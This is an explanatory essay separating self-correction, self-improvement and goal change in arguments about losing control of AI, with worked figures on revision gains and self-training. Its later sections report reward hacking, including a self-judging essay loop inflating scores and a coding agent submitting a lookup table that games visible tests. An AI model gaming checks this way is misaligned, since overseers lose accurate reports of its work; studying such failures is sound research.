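# Telling apart self-correction, self-improvement and goal change in AI risk arguments

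## Three kinds of change and the questions that separate them

Arguments that people could lose control of artificial intelligence often rely on a claim such as "this AI improves itself", which can mean three different things. For example, a coding assistant, which writes and repairs software on request, might write a function, run the tests, see one fail and rewrite the function. The next user then gets the same assistant as before. The assistant might instead write several thousand practice problems that its maker uses to train the next version, so every later user gets a better assistant. Or something the assistant does might change the goal of its work from software that runs properly to software that passes the tests, whether or not it runs properly.

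These readings support very different conclusions about control. A reader can infer almost nothing about control from a rewritten function. A better successor matters more because it may help develop the version after that. A change in the assistant's aim matters even if the assistant has become no more capable.

### The parts of the system

Most systems under discussion are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its **weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so the model answers the thousandth question of the day with the same weights it used for the first.

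The **context** is everything the model has to work from at a given moment: the instruction, any documents, tool results, and its own output so far. An **episode** is one run on one task, from the first instruction to the last output. The context is discarded when the episode ends.

A bare model answers once and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a **scaffold** of prompts, memory, tools and code that lets it act, look at the result and act again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this scaffold the harness and notes that people can inspect and edit it from outside. The agent can also inspect and edit its own scaffold.

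Calling a change an improvement also requires an **evaluator**, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a version of itself or of its outputs that is better according to some evaluator.

The **objective** is what the system's behaviour is directed at. Here the word can mean a written instruction ("fix this bug"), the reward that training increased (such as the share of tests passed), or a learned disposition, which is a tendency that training left in the weights. These three can conflict. An assistant that is instructed to fix the bug, but was rewarded in training for passing tests, may have a disposition to make the tests pass by any available means. Anyone who claims that an AI "changed its goal" should say which of the three changed.

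### Context, weights and objective as three variables

Write c for the context, θ (theta) for the weights and u for the objective. What the system does then depends on all three:

behaviour = f(c, θ, u)

**In-task self-correction** changes only c. The model produces a first answer from a starting context c₀. Adding that answer and some criticism or a test result to the context gives a new context c₁, and the second answer is f(c₁, θ, u). Whether the second answer is better than the first has to be tested. Either way, c₁ disappears when the episode ends, and the next task starts from a fresh context with the same θ.

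In **weight-level self-improvement**, the system helps to replace θ with θ′ or to produce a successor with its own weights. It might generate training data, score candidate answers or write the training code. A company that retrains a model on textbooks also replaces θ, but this is not self-improvement because the model did not contribute to the change. After the change, every episode runs on θ′, including those of users who had no part in it.

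In **goal self-modification**, the system itself causes u to be replaced with u′. The change need not be an improvement, and whether it counts as one can depend on which goal is used to judge it, since a switch from u to u′ will often be a loss under u and a gain under u′. Formal models of goal-changing agents make this asymmetry precise.

The notation is awkward because no file in a language model holds u. A written instruction is in the context, a learned disposition is in the weights, and the training reward is in the code that runs the training. So u cannot change unless something else does. It has its own letter because the same sort of physical change can either alter u or leave it as it was. Suppose two updates change the assistant's weights by the same amount. One makes the assistant quicker at finding bugs, and the other makes it indifferent to any bug that no test catches. Both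 replace θ with θ′, and a reader could not tell them apart by comparing the two lists of numbers. Only the second update also changes u. If the assistant helped to cause it, that update is both weight-level self-improvement (at least by the evaluator's score) and goal self-modification.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) offers a precedent for separating the terms in this way. It describes an agent's state with distinct symbols for its parameters, prompts, memory and goals, among others. Yang also ranks self-improvement by the component that changes, from the current answer, rated low risk, through memory, skills, prompts and weights, to the machinery that proposes and judges future improvements, rated high or very high risk. The ranking does not include goals, and Yang discusses "bounded goal evolution" separately. The paper is a design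 proposal without experiments, so the risk ratings are one author's judgement.

### Four questions

Most claims of self-improvement come apart under four questions.

1. What changed?
2. Did the change outlast the episode?
3. Who or what judged it better?
4. Did the standard of "better" itself change?

Whether a change lasts is usually the easiest question to answer, and the answer rules out a lot. Chen and colleagues order the improvements that systems make during use by how long they last: revised outputs disappear when the episode ends, weight updates made on the fly for a particular query or user last a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely. A lasting change is therefore not necessarily a change to the weights. For example, a note in a memory file will still be there tomorrow even if the weights θ are unchanged.

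An improvement is only as credible as the judge that certified it. A proof checker does not accept a false proof, while a model's confidence in its own work is easy to obtain and easy to game. Chen and colleagues find that, across the papers they read, demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the judge is more reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

The last question is separate because the way a system's work is judged can change while the standard stays the same. If the coding assistant's maker replaces a test suite that misses bugs with one that catches more, the standard is still working software, and it is now measured better. If the new suite no longer checks whether the software works, the standard has changed. From the outside, both changes look like a test update. A changed standard is only a warning sign that the objective has changed,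 because the system may have played no part in changing the standard, or its behaviour may still serve the old objective.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that is a good exercise in separating the three kinds of change. The AI company gives each new version of its model Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. It would be careless to describe this as an AI making AI 52 times better, because the test measures only how much faster the training code runs.

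But Claude was changing training code for a different and much smaller model. It rewrote the code, ran it, timed it and tried again, which is in-task self-correction, even though the task was about AI. The faster code can outlast the episode, but Claude's weights don't change. Anthropic had fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, using a clock and a set of correctness checks, so the standard didn't change either. The rise from 3 to 52 is a difference between two models that Anthropic made, and the test cannot show how much of that difference Claude itself contributed. The result is decent evidence of a skill that weight-level self-improvement would need, but it isn't an example of such self-improvement.

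### Where the bundled picture comes from

People treated these kinds of change as one before language models existed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine, predicted that an "explosion" would follow, and added that the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". He discusses successors and objectives within a few lines of each other. His better-known 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the phrase "intelligence explosion" famous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later coined "seed AI" for a system that, in the wording of LessWrong's *Seed AI*, improves itself by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention". The reasoning, the goals and the test for a good modification could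 all be in that code, and a rewrite could change any of them, so it was natural to think of them together. This view fits a language model less well, because its instructions, weights and evaluator are in different places, and different people often control access to them.

Later definitions did not separate the three kinds of change. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes definitions of several dozen terms, from Good to June 2026. They concern how capable the system becomes, how fast research goes or how fast the economy grows. None specifies what happens to the system's objective. Stephen Omohundro's 2007 definition has a self-improving AI "make changes to itself in order to improve itself", which leaves open what changes and by whose standard it is an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) had already tried to define and sort the types of self-improving software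 in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, so the complaint that the vocabulary needs sorting is at least a decade old.

### What researchers mean now

Chen and colleagues renewed that complaint in July 2026, drawing on a much larger set of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026. They object to the field's "self-X" terms, such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve, because each names a mechanism and obscures how ambitious the work is. For example, a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake gets the same label as an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

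Their replacement is a grid with two axes. One records what the system improves, in four categories:

- its behaviour during use (393 papers);
- its weights, through a training phase that runs on data, rewards or teaching signals from the system itself (340);
- its evaluator (318);
- the research process that produces new AI methods (139).

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who validates the improvement. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may score the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy, or the system may generate, check and apply its changes with no human review.

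The grid is an advance on the "self-X" words, but its columns do not correspond to c, θ and u. The category for behaviour during use includes revised answers, which change only the context, as well as on-the-fly weight updates and edits to the scaffold. The grid has no column for u, which Chen and colleagues say they left out on purpose; both axes take "the objective as given". They do describe a failure that this omission hides, which they call frame lock-in. An improvement loop can be honest, stable and well anchored in outside evidence while it keeps optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing, and nothing inside the loop will detect the problem. Frame lock-in is almost the opposite of goal self-modification, because u stays fixed when it should change, and the grid cannot show either.

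Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria for improvement, leaving no fixed anchor. The survey matters to arguments about control chiefly because nearly all of its 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, mostly with people still auditing the outcome. The boom in self-improvement research is therefore poor evidence that systems are rewriting their own standards. It isn't strong evidence that they aren't, either, because the corpus is a sample, one person classified the papers, and, as Chen and colleagues note, work inside the leading companies is visible only to the extent that the companies publish it.

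### What companies mean

Leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay wrote in September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work fully autonomously. RSI is not new by the looser definition. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Elon Musk had said in March, of his company xAI, that "every successive model is built by the one before it", though he conceded that the process was not yet fully automated.

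The same company's work can count as recursive self-improvement under one definition and not under another. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called that process recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic used the same term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible because they use the term for different things. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since split the term into a "maximalist" version with an autonomously designed successor and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

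OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead left the term undefined. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) refers to "progress toward RSI" and "aligned, full RSI" without explaining what would count as either. It does define a more modest milestone that the company says it has reached, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it states that people still set the research priorities. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day of publication that the post never spells out the abbreviation, and guessed that RSI was "their new AGI" (artificial general intelligence), another term whose meaning depends on who is using it.

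These definitions vary along one dimension, the share of the work of making the next model that the AI does. That share concerns θ and successors. A system could meet even Anthropic's strict definition and give its successor exactly the same objective. Popular accounts tend to add a change of objective without arguing for it. Der Spiegel (2026), in an article on RSI, wrote that future AI algorithms could "set their own goals and optimize themselves accordingly", and a reader could easily conclude that self-improvement involves goal change.

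Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal". When Anthropic writes that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, it means choosing which problems to work on. A system that picks its own research problems to serve an objective somebody gave it has gained a good deal of autonomy, but its u has not changed.

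## Checking whether the correction ends with the task

The quickest way to recognise in-task self-correction is to ask whether the change outlasted the episode. Some experiments on this kind of revision show gains of 25 points or more, while others show losses. Counting the right answers that revision spoils, as well as the wrong ones it fixes, resolves much of the apparent contradiction.

### Generate, critique, revise

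The standard procedure is a loop in which only the context changes. The model first writes an answer. It then writes a critique in response to a second prompt, which contains the question and the answer, and a revised answer in response to a third, which adds the critique. These steps can be repeated, and some versions combine the critique and revision in one prompt.

It matters where the critique gets its information. In intrinsic self-correction, the model uses only the question and its own text. In externally guided revision, it also gets new information, such as a failed test, an error message from a database, a search result or a remark from a person. A coding assistant that reruns its tests is doing externally guided revision. If it fixes an error this way, that shows it can use an error message, but doesn't show whether it would have noticed the error without one.

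Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, and Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, made the loop popular in 2023. People often cite them together, but they use different kinds of feedback, as Igitkhanian and Arakelyan explain in *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026). In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the answer also comments on it and rewrites it over several passes. Reflexion starts from an external reward or evaluation, turns it into written advice, and stores the advice in memory for the next attempt.

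Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount that critics also argued some earlier gains had depended on labels showing which answers were wrong. Such labels help a lot because an experimenter who sends back only the wrong answers gives the model no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. By 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, almost every new system in their survey tied its critique to an outside signal such as a program's output, a retrieved document or a solver.

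Other researchers tried to train the missing skill. In SCoRe (2024), Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. *ThinkTwice* (2026) jointly trains small models to solve problems and refine their solutions, and reports gains in both on mathematics. This training changes the weights, so the model keeps the skill of correcting itself after the task ends, but not the individual corrections.

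### What a second pass repairs and what it breaks

The most detailed count comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026), which studied intrinsic self-correction in 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from three benchmarks, or standard test sets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Each model answered a question, then received it again with its own answer and an instruction to reconsider, without search results, tools or any hint about whether it had been right. The study covers 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

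Each question has one of four outcomes. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. Zhang defines the recovery rate as the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate as the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Write a for the initial accuracy, R for the recovery rate and H for the harm rate. A share 1 − a of the questions is open to repair and a share a is open to damage, so the change in accuracy is

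Δ = (1 − a) × R − a × H

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any test. It also explains how accuracy could rise sharply in one case and fall in another, even though the recovery rate was the same. The two cases were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,319 | 3,270 |
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
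| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate (R) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate (H) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy (Δ) | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

For the small model, the formula gives

0.8256 × 0.3499 − 0.1744 × 0.1913 = 0.2889 − 0.0334 = 0.2555

and for the large one

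0.1067 × 0.3496 − 0.8933 × 0.0544 = 0.0373 − 0.0486 = −0.0113

The large model's harm rate was less than a third of the small model's, but the large model still ended with fewer right answers than it started with, because it had 2,921 right answers to spoil and only 349 wrong ones to repair. It would have broken even at a harm rate of about 4.2%. The small model started with only 230 right answers and repaired enough wrong ones that it would have finished 151 answers ahead even if it had spoiled all 230.

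A large gain from revision can indicate a poor first attempt. A score of 17.4% is low for school arithmetic, and part of the gain may come from how the experiment elicited and scored the first answer. Zhang warns that the prompts and scoring rules varied between settings and can alter the measured changes. Only two of the 82 settings had full before-and-after records available for checking, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

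Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 settings: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

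### When rereading helps

A model is more likely to fix its own answer without help if the answer is easy to check. In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games, again without outside feedback. Revision improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark.

The biggest and steadiest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and expert-level questions.

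When a model has no clear way to check its answer, reconsidering can make the answer worse, as the word games show. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It apparently treated the request to reconsider as a request to change the clue.

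Stav and colleagues compared the revised answer with a single first answer. But a second pass uses extra computation, and a second attempt from scratch might do just as well. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* and also had human volunteers do the same two passes. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. The strongest of the five models, DeepSeek-R1, went from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four stayed level or got worse. No model's revisions were statistically better than new answers drawn from scratch. When guessing the rating that went with a film review, all five models moved further from the true rating on the second pass.

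Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. That seems too strong, because the people in the experiment improved without any. A SAT puzzle also contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, so a second pass can do work that the first pass skipped. Their data do show that a model asked to reflect may not do this work.

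Some evidence suggests modest gains outside logic puzzles. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), an explicit critique step improved revision in most settings. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. Further rounds continued to fix some wrong answers and made few correct answers wrong.

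### How far small-model results carry over

The formula applies to any model because it uses only counts of answers, but recovery and harm rates from small models are a poor guide to the rates in large ones.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan gave small models an unusually easy version of the task. Each model saw its wrong answer alongside the right one, wrote itself a hint that did not give the answer away, and tried the question again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average. They argue that a model that fails after seeing the right answer is unlikely to succeed without it. This is convincing for the models they tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but they do not extend the claim to the largest systems.

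More capable models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that weaker models make more shallow errors, which are easy to fix, while the errors that remain in a stronger model are deeper. The comparison covers few models, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

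Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do some of their correcting during the first attempt, so a separate second pass has less to fix. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the models' working. On arithmetic problems, models from the R1 family reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the planted error in the text, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, backtracked openly much more often. A reader therefore cannot rely on the visible working to see what a model corrected.

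Larger commercial models seem to gain little from unaided revision. Stav and colleagues found that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning questions. They suggest that a strong model has little room to improve, and the formula supports that explanation in this case. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had plenty of room on the expert-level questions and rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. Their figures imply that it corrected about 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 27% of its right ones, so revision on that test was close to reshuffling uncertain guesses. Tao and colleagues also tested two models from the GPT-5 series and, as in their main experiment, found no reliable improvement.

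Models don't always fix their errors, even when they receive a detailed error report. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use tools under strict constraints, a checker explained each violation. Claude Opus 4.6 then corrected 65.4% of its errors, the best result, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%.

On this evidence, a better first guess for a leading model revising its answers unaided is a small change in either direction, with larger gains where the answer is easy to check. It would be a mistake to quote the 25-point gain of an 8-billion-parameter model as a forecast for a leading one. These models have newer successors, so the guess needs to be tested again.

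### Start a fresh episode

There is a simple way to find out whether a correction ended with the task.

1. Choose a set of tasks and score the system's first attempts.
2. Let the system revise its answers, and score them again.
3. End the episode. Clear the conversation and any stored memory, restore the working files, and confirm that the model version has not changed.
4. Start a new episode for each task, add some new tasks of the same kind, and score the first attempts again.

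If the new first attempts are no better than the old ones, the gain existed only in the context. Llama-3.1-8B should start at about 17% on GSM8K again and would have to revise its answers to get back to 43%. This is guaranteed for a model with frozen weights and no memory, because it keeps nothing from the earlier context.

The comparison has to be between first attempts from different episodes. A model trained by a method like SCoRe will probably improve between its first and second answers in every fresh episode. That improvement reflects a stable skill, so it isn't evidence that the skill grew during use.

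Restoring the files prevents us from mistaking a better product for a better system. If the coding assistant repairs a function and the repaired code stays in the project, the next run will pass the tests even if the assistant has learned nothing. New tasks guard against a similar mistake, in which the system has merely stored a few answers. The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real gain from chance. A score of 17% on 1,319 new questions will typically vary by about a point by chance, so a lasting 25-point gain would be obvious, but detecting a one-point gain would require repeated runs.

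If the first attempts remain better, some change outlasted the episode. The tester can then restore only the stored memory. If the gain appears only with the memory in place, the gain comes from the memory. Reflexion's written advice could pass from one attempt to the next in this way. If the gain remains with the memory cleared, the tester should look for changed scaffold code or new weights.

A model's own account of what it has learned can't replace this test. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models' explanations of their errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations could diverge from both, so a convincing apology at the end of one episode is weak evidence of how the model will behave in the next.

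### Why the gains level off

A reader might still expect many rounds of correction to add up to something large. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if the recovery and harm rates stay the same from round to round. In the notation used above, accuracy after one more round is

a_next = a × (1 − H) + (1 − a) × R

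Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at the level

L = R / (R + H)

Each round closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to L, so the model's accuracy approaches L regardless of where it starts.

For the two Llama models, this level is about 64.7% for the small one and 86.5% for the large one. The large model started above its level, at 89.3%, so revision lowered its accuracy. The small model started far below its level, at 17.4%. If its rates held, its accuracy would rise to 43.0%, 54.7% and 60.1% over three rounds, though only the first rise is measured. The gains are 25.5, 11.7 and 5.4 points, each a little under half of the one before.

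Real rates may not stay constant, because the easy repairs probably come first. But Yang and colleagues found that the predicted curves closely matched the results of five rounds of revision in eight models. Most of these models were small, and all are now old.

An outside check can raise the level a lot. If a perfect checker stops every harmful change, H is zero and L is 100%, provided the model can sometimes repair each kind of error. Ordinary checks achieve less. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes database queries and revises them with feedback. With one mid-sized model, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 89.5% in three rounds. Three or four rounds produced most of the available gain, and further rounds did little for strong models and could harm weaker ones.

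Improvement compounds only if each gain helps produce the next. In-task correction can't do this across tasks, because the next episode begins with the same initial accuracy, recovery rate and harm rate as the last one. Somebody has to carry the gain over, for example by training the model on transcripts of its successful corrections. An AI agent can still do serious damage in a single long episode, as incidents in 2026 showed, but that danger doesn't depend on the system becoming more capable between tasks.

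### When the score rises and the work gets worse

So far, "better" has meant closer to a known right answer. In practice, the loop usually works towards a stand-in, such as a set of tests or a score from another model, and repeated revision can exploit the stand-in's weaknesses. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, and it can happen without any change to the weights.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge used the same written criteria that human readers received. Over five rounds of editing, its scores climbed well above the human ratings, which had dropped by the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time without the editing history, stayed close to the human readers. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant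 when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. So the loop itself, and the context that the two roles shared, caused much of the gap. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human ratings of its later drafts went up.

A system can sway a judge more easily than a test, but a test covers only what its writer thought of. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied systems that fix reported bugs in real software projects in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. Because a new bug report rarely comes with a test, the system writes its own and revises its code until the test passes. In one case, the bug affected how a web page displayed stored data. The revised code passed the system's test, which used a single simple example, but failed the developers' test, which tried several other kinds of data.

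With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loop revised 220 fixes that had failed the generated test, and 22 of them then passed it. Of those 22, eight also passed the developers' hidden tests and 14 failed. One of the eight had already been correct before revision, and the loop broke two other fixes that had worked, so the net gain was five correct fixes, whereas the loop's own measure showed 22. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the result concerns one kind of loop and does not show that all test-guided revision makes code worse.

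In larger projects, the work can get worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects. The agents could see tests for each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. One project was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex agent first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected candidates by their visible score, so it chose the table over the compiler.

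Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the pieces failed to work together, as with a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, but no model closed the gap. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the same problem can arise whether a process adjusts weights, selects among candidates or rewrites text, and recommends keeping evidence of quality that the process is not optimising. In the compiler case, the hidden tests provided that evidence. Showing the agent more of what matters is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on one database project fell from 35 points to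 9, but the gap on the compiler project grew by 25. If someone accepts a lookup table as a compiler, it stays in the project until someone notices the mistake.

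## Checking whether the weights or a successor changed

If a tester clears a system's memory and restores its original scaffold, and the system's first attempts are still better than before, it is running on different weights. The tester still has to find out whether the system helped change them.

A system can help change its own weights by producing the data or rewards used to retrain it, or help create a successor by doing some of the research. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that scaffold updates are usually faster and easier to reverse, while model updates are slower and more stable, and their gains spread across many tasks. A mistake in the weights also spreads across many tasks.

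### Training on its own output

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, changes a model's weights by training it on its own successful reasoning. The model works through questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning. A program keeps the reasoning that reached the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it sees the right answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program trains the model on everything it kept, and the retrained model goes through the questions again. The evaluator compares only the final answer with an answer key, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer also goes into the training data.

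Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the model mark its own work. It wrote several replies to each request, scored them against written criteria, and was then trained to favour the replies it had scored highest. Over successive rounds it became better at both following instructions and judging. The criteria stayed the same, but the judge changed every round because it had the same weights as the model it was judging.

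SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), teaches a model to prepare its own training material. One experiment tried to get the contents of a short text into the weights, so that the model could later answer questions about the text without having it in the context. It worked like this:

1. The model reads the text and writes a "self-edit", which here is a set of notes on what follows from the text.
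2. A training program adjusts the weights using those notes.
3. The adjusted model answers questions about the text, which it can no longer see.
4. Its score becomes the reward for the self-edit.
5. After many such trials, further training makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that earned high rewards.

After training on the raw text alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. After it had learned to write notes, training on its own notes resulted in 47.0% correct answers, compared with 46.3% for training on notes by GPT-4.1, a far more capable model.

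SEAL changes the weights in steps 2 and 5. Step 2 teaches the model one text, while step 5 makes it better at preparing material for later updates. This difference matters for any argument about runaway improvement because only step 5 could make improvement compound. People still chose the texts and decided how to score the answers. Zweiger and colleagues found that over a series of updates, the model forgot some of what earlier updates had taught it.

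### How self-training can rise and then collapse

Suppose a model answers the same mathematics question ten times and six of the answers are 42. A training program without an answer key could treat 42 as correct and reward those six attempts. This is reasonable at first, since the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. But the reward measures only agreement, so a model that answered 1 to every question would receive the full reward.

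Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which used majority agreement as the reward. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with training on correct answers. With prolonged training it collapsed, as the models learned to give the same answer regardless of the question. The reward stayed high throughout the collapse, so monitoring the reward alone would not have detected it.

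Chen and colleagues found that self-training works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades elsewhere. They list other ways a self-training loop can fail, including model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer information it had learned, and diversity collapse, in which its answers become increasingly similar.

Self-training can still be useful despite these results, because a developer can stop before the collapse and keep the best version, which has really improved. But a graph that ends at the peak can't support a claim that the loop would have kept improving the model. To judge that claim, readers need to see accuracy on independent questions for the whole run, including after the peak.

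### Agents that train another model

The second route needs an agent that can do research. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) assigned a group of agents to post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public NVIDIA contest of logic puzzles with about 4,000 entries. Post-training is the later stage of training that prepares a model for particular kinds of work.

People first built a working setup with a starting model, a data pipeline, and code for training and testing. In each round, eight identical agents took fresh copies of this setup. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training. A separate agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the instructions for the next round. The meta agent had to follow fixed rules that it could read but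 not edit.

The agents ran four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention between the initial setup and the final submission. The human-written setup already scored 0.80. The agents' final model scored 0.86 on the contest's public leaderboard and ranked eighth, while the top human entry scored 0.87.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human setup) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
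| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, and had raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. They then gave those puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on equations fell, but the leaderboard score did not, so the apparent weakness was not limiting the leaderboard score. For round 4, the meta agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while improving the leaderboard score.

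Shi and colleagues regard this as the most important result, because the system changed "what counted as evidence". That fairly describes the change to the internal test, but the fixed rules already required the meta agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for gaps between it and the internal test. The meta agent did useful research work by noticing such a gap and responding sensibly. The objective, which people had chosen, stayed the same. Without an outside score for comparison, the agents might well have reported 0.93 as a success.

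The agents consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so part of their progress may be specific to it. Testing on puzzles that no agent had used for feedback would give a cleaner measure. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the result comes from one campaign on one model and one benchmark. They ran the same system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human result for comparison and claim only that the process ran to completion.

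The newly trained Nemotron model also did not become the researcher for the next round, a step that the argument for runaway improvement depends on. Every round began from the same human-made setup, and only written instructions and a log of earlier findings carried over, both of which belong to the scaffold. A-Evolve-Training is therefore good evidence that agents can produce a better model, but it doesn't show a model producing another that is better at making models.

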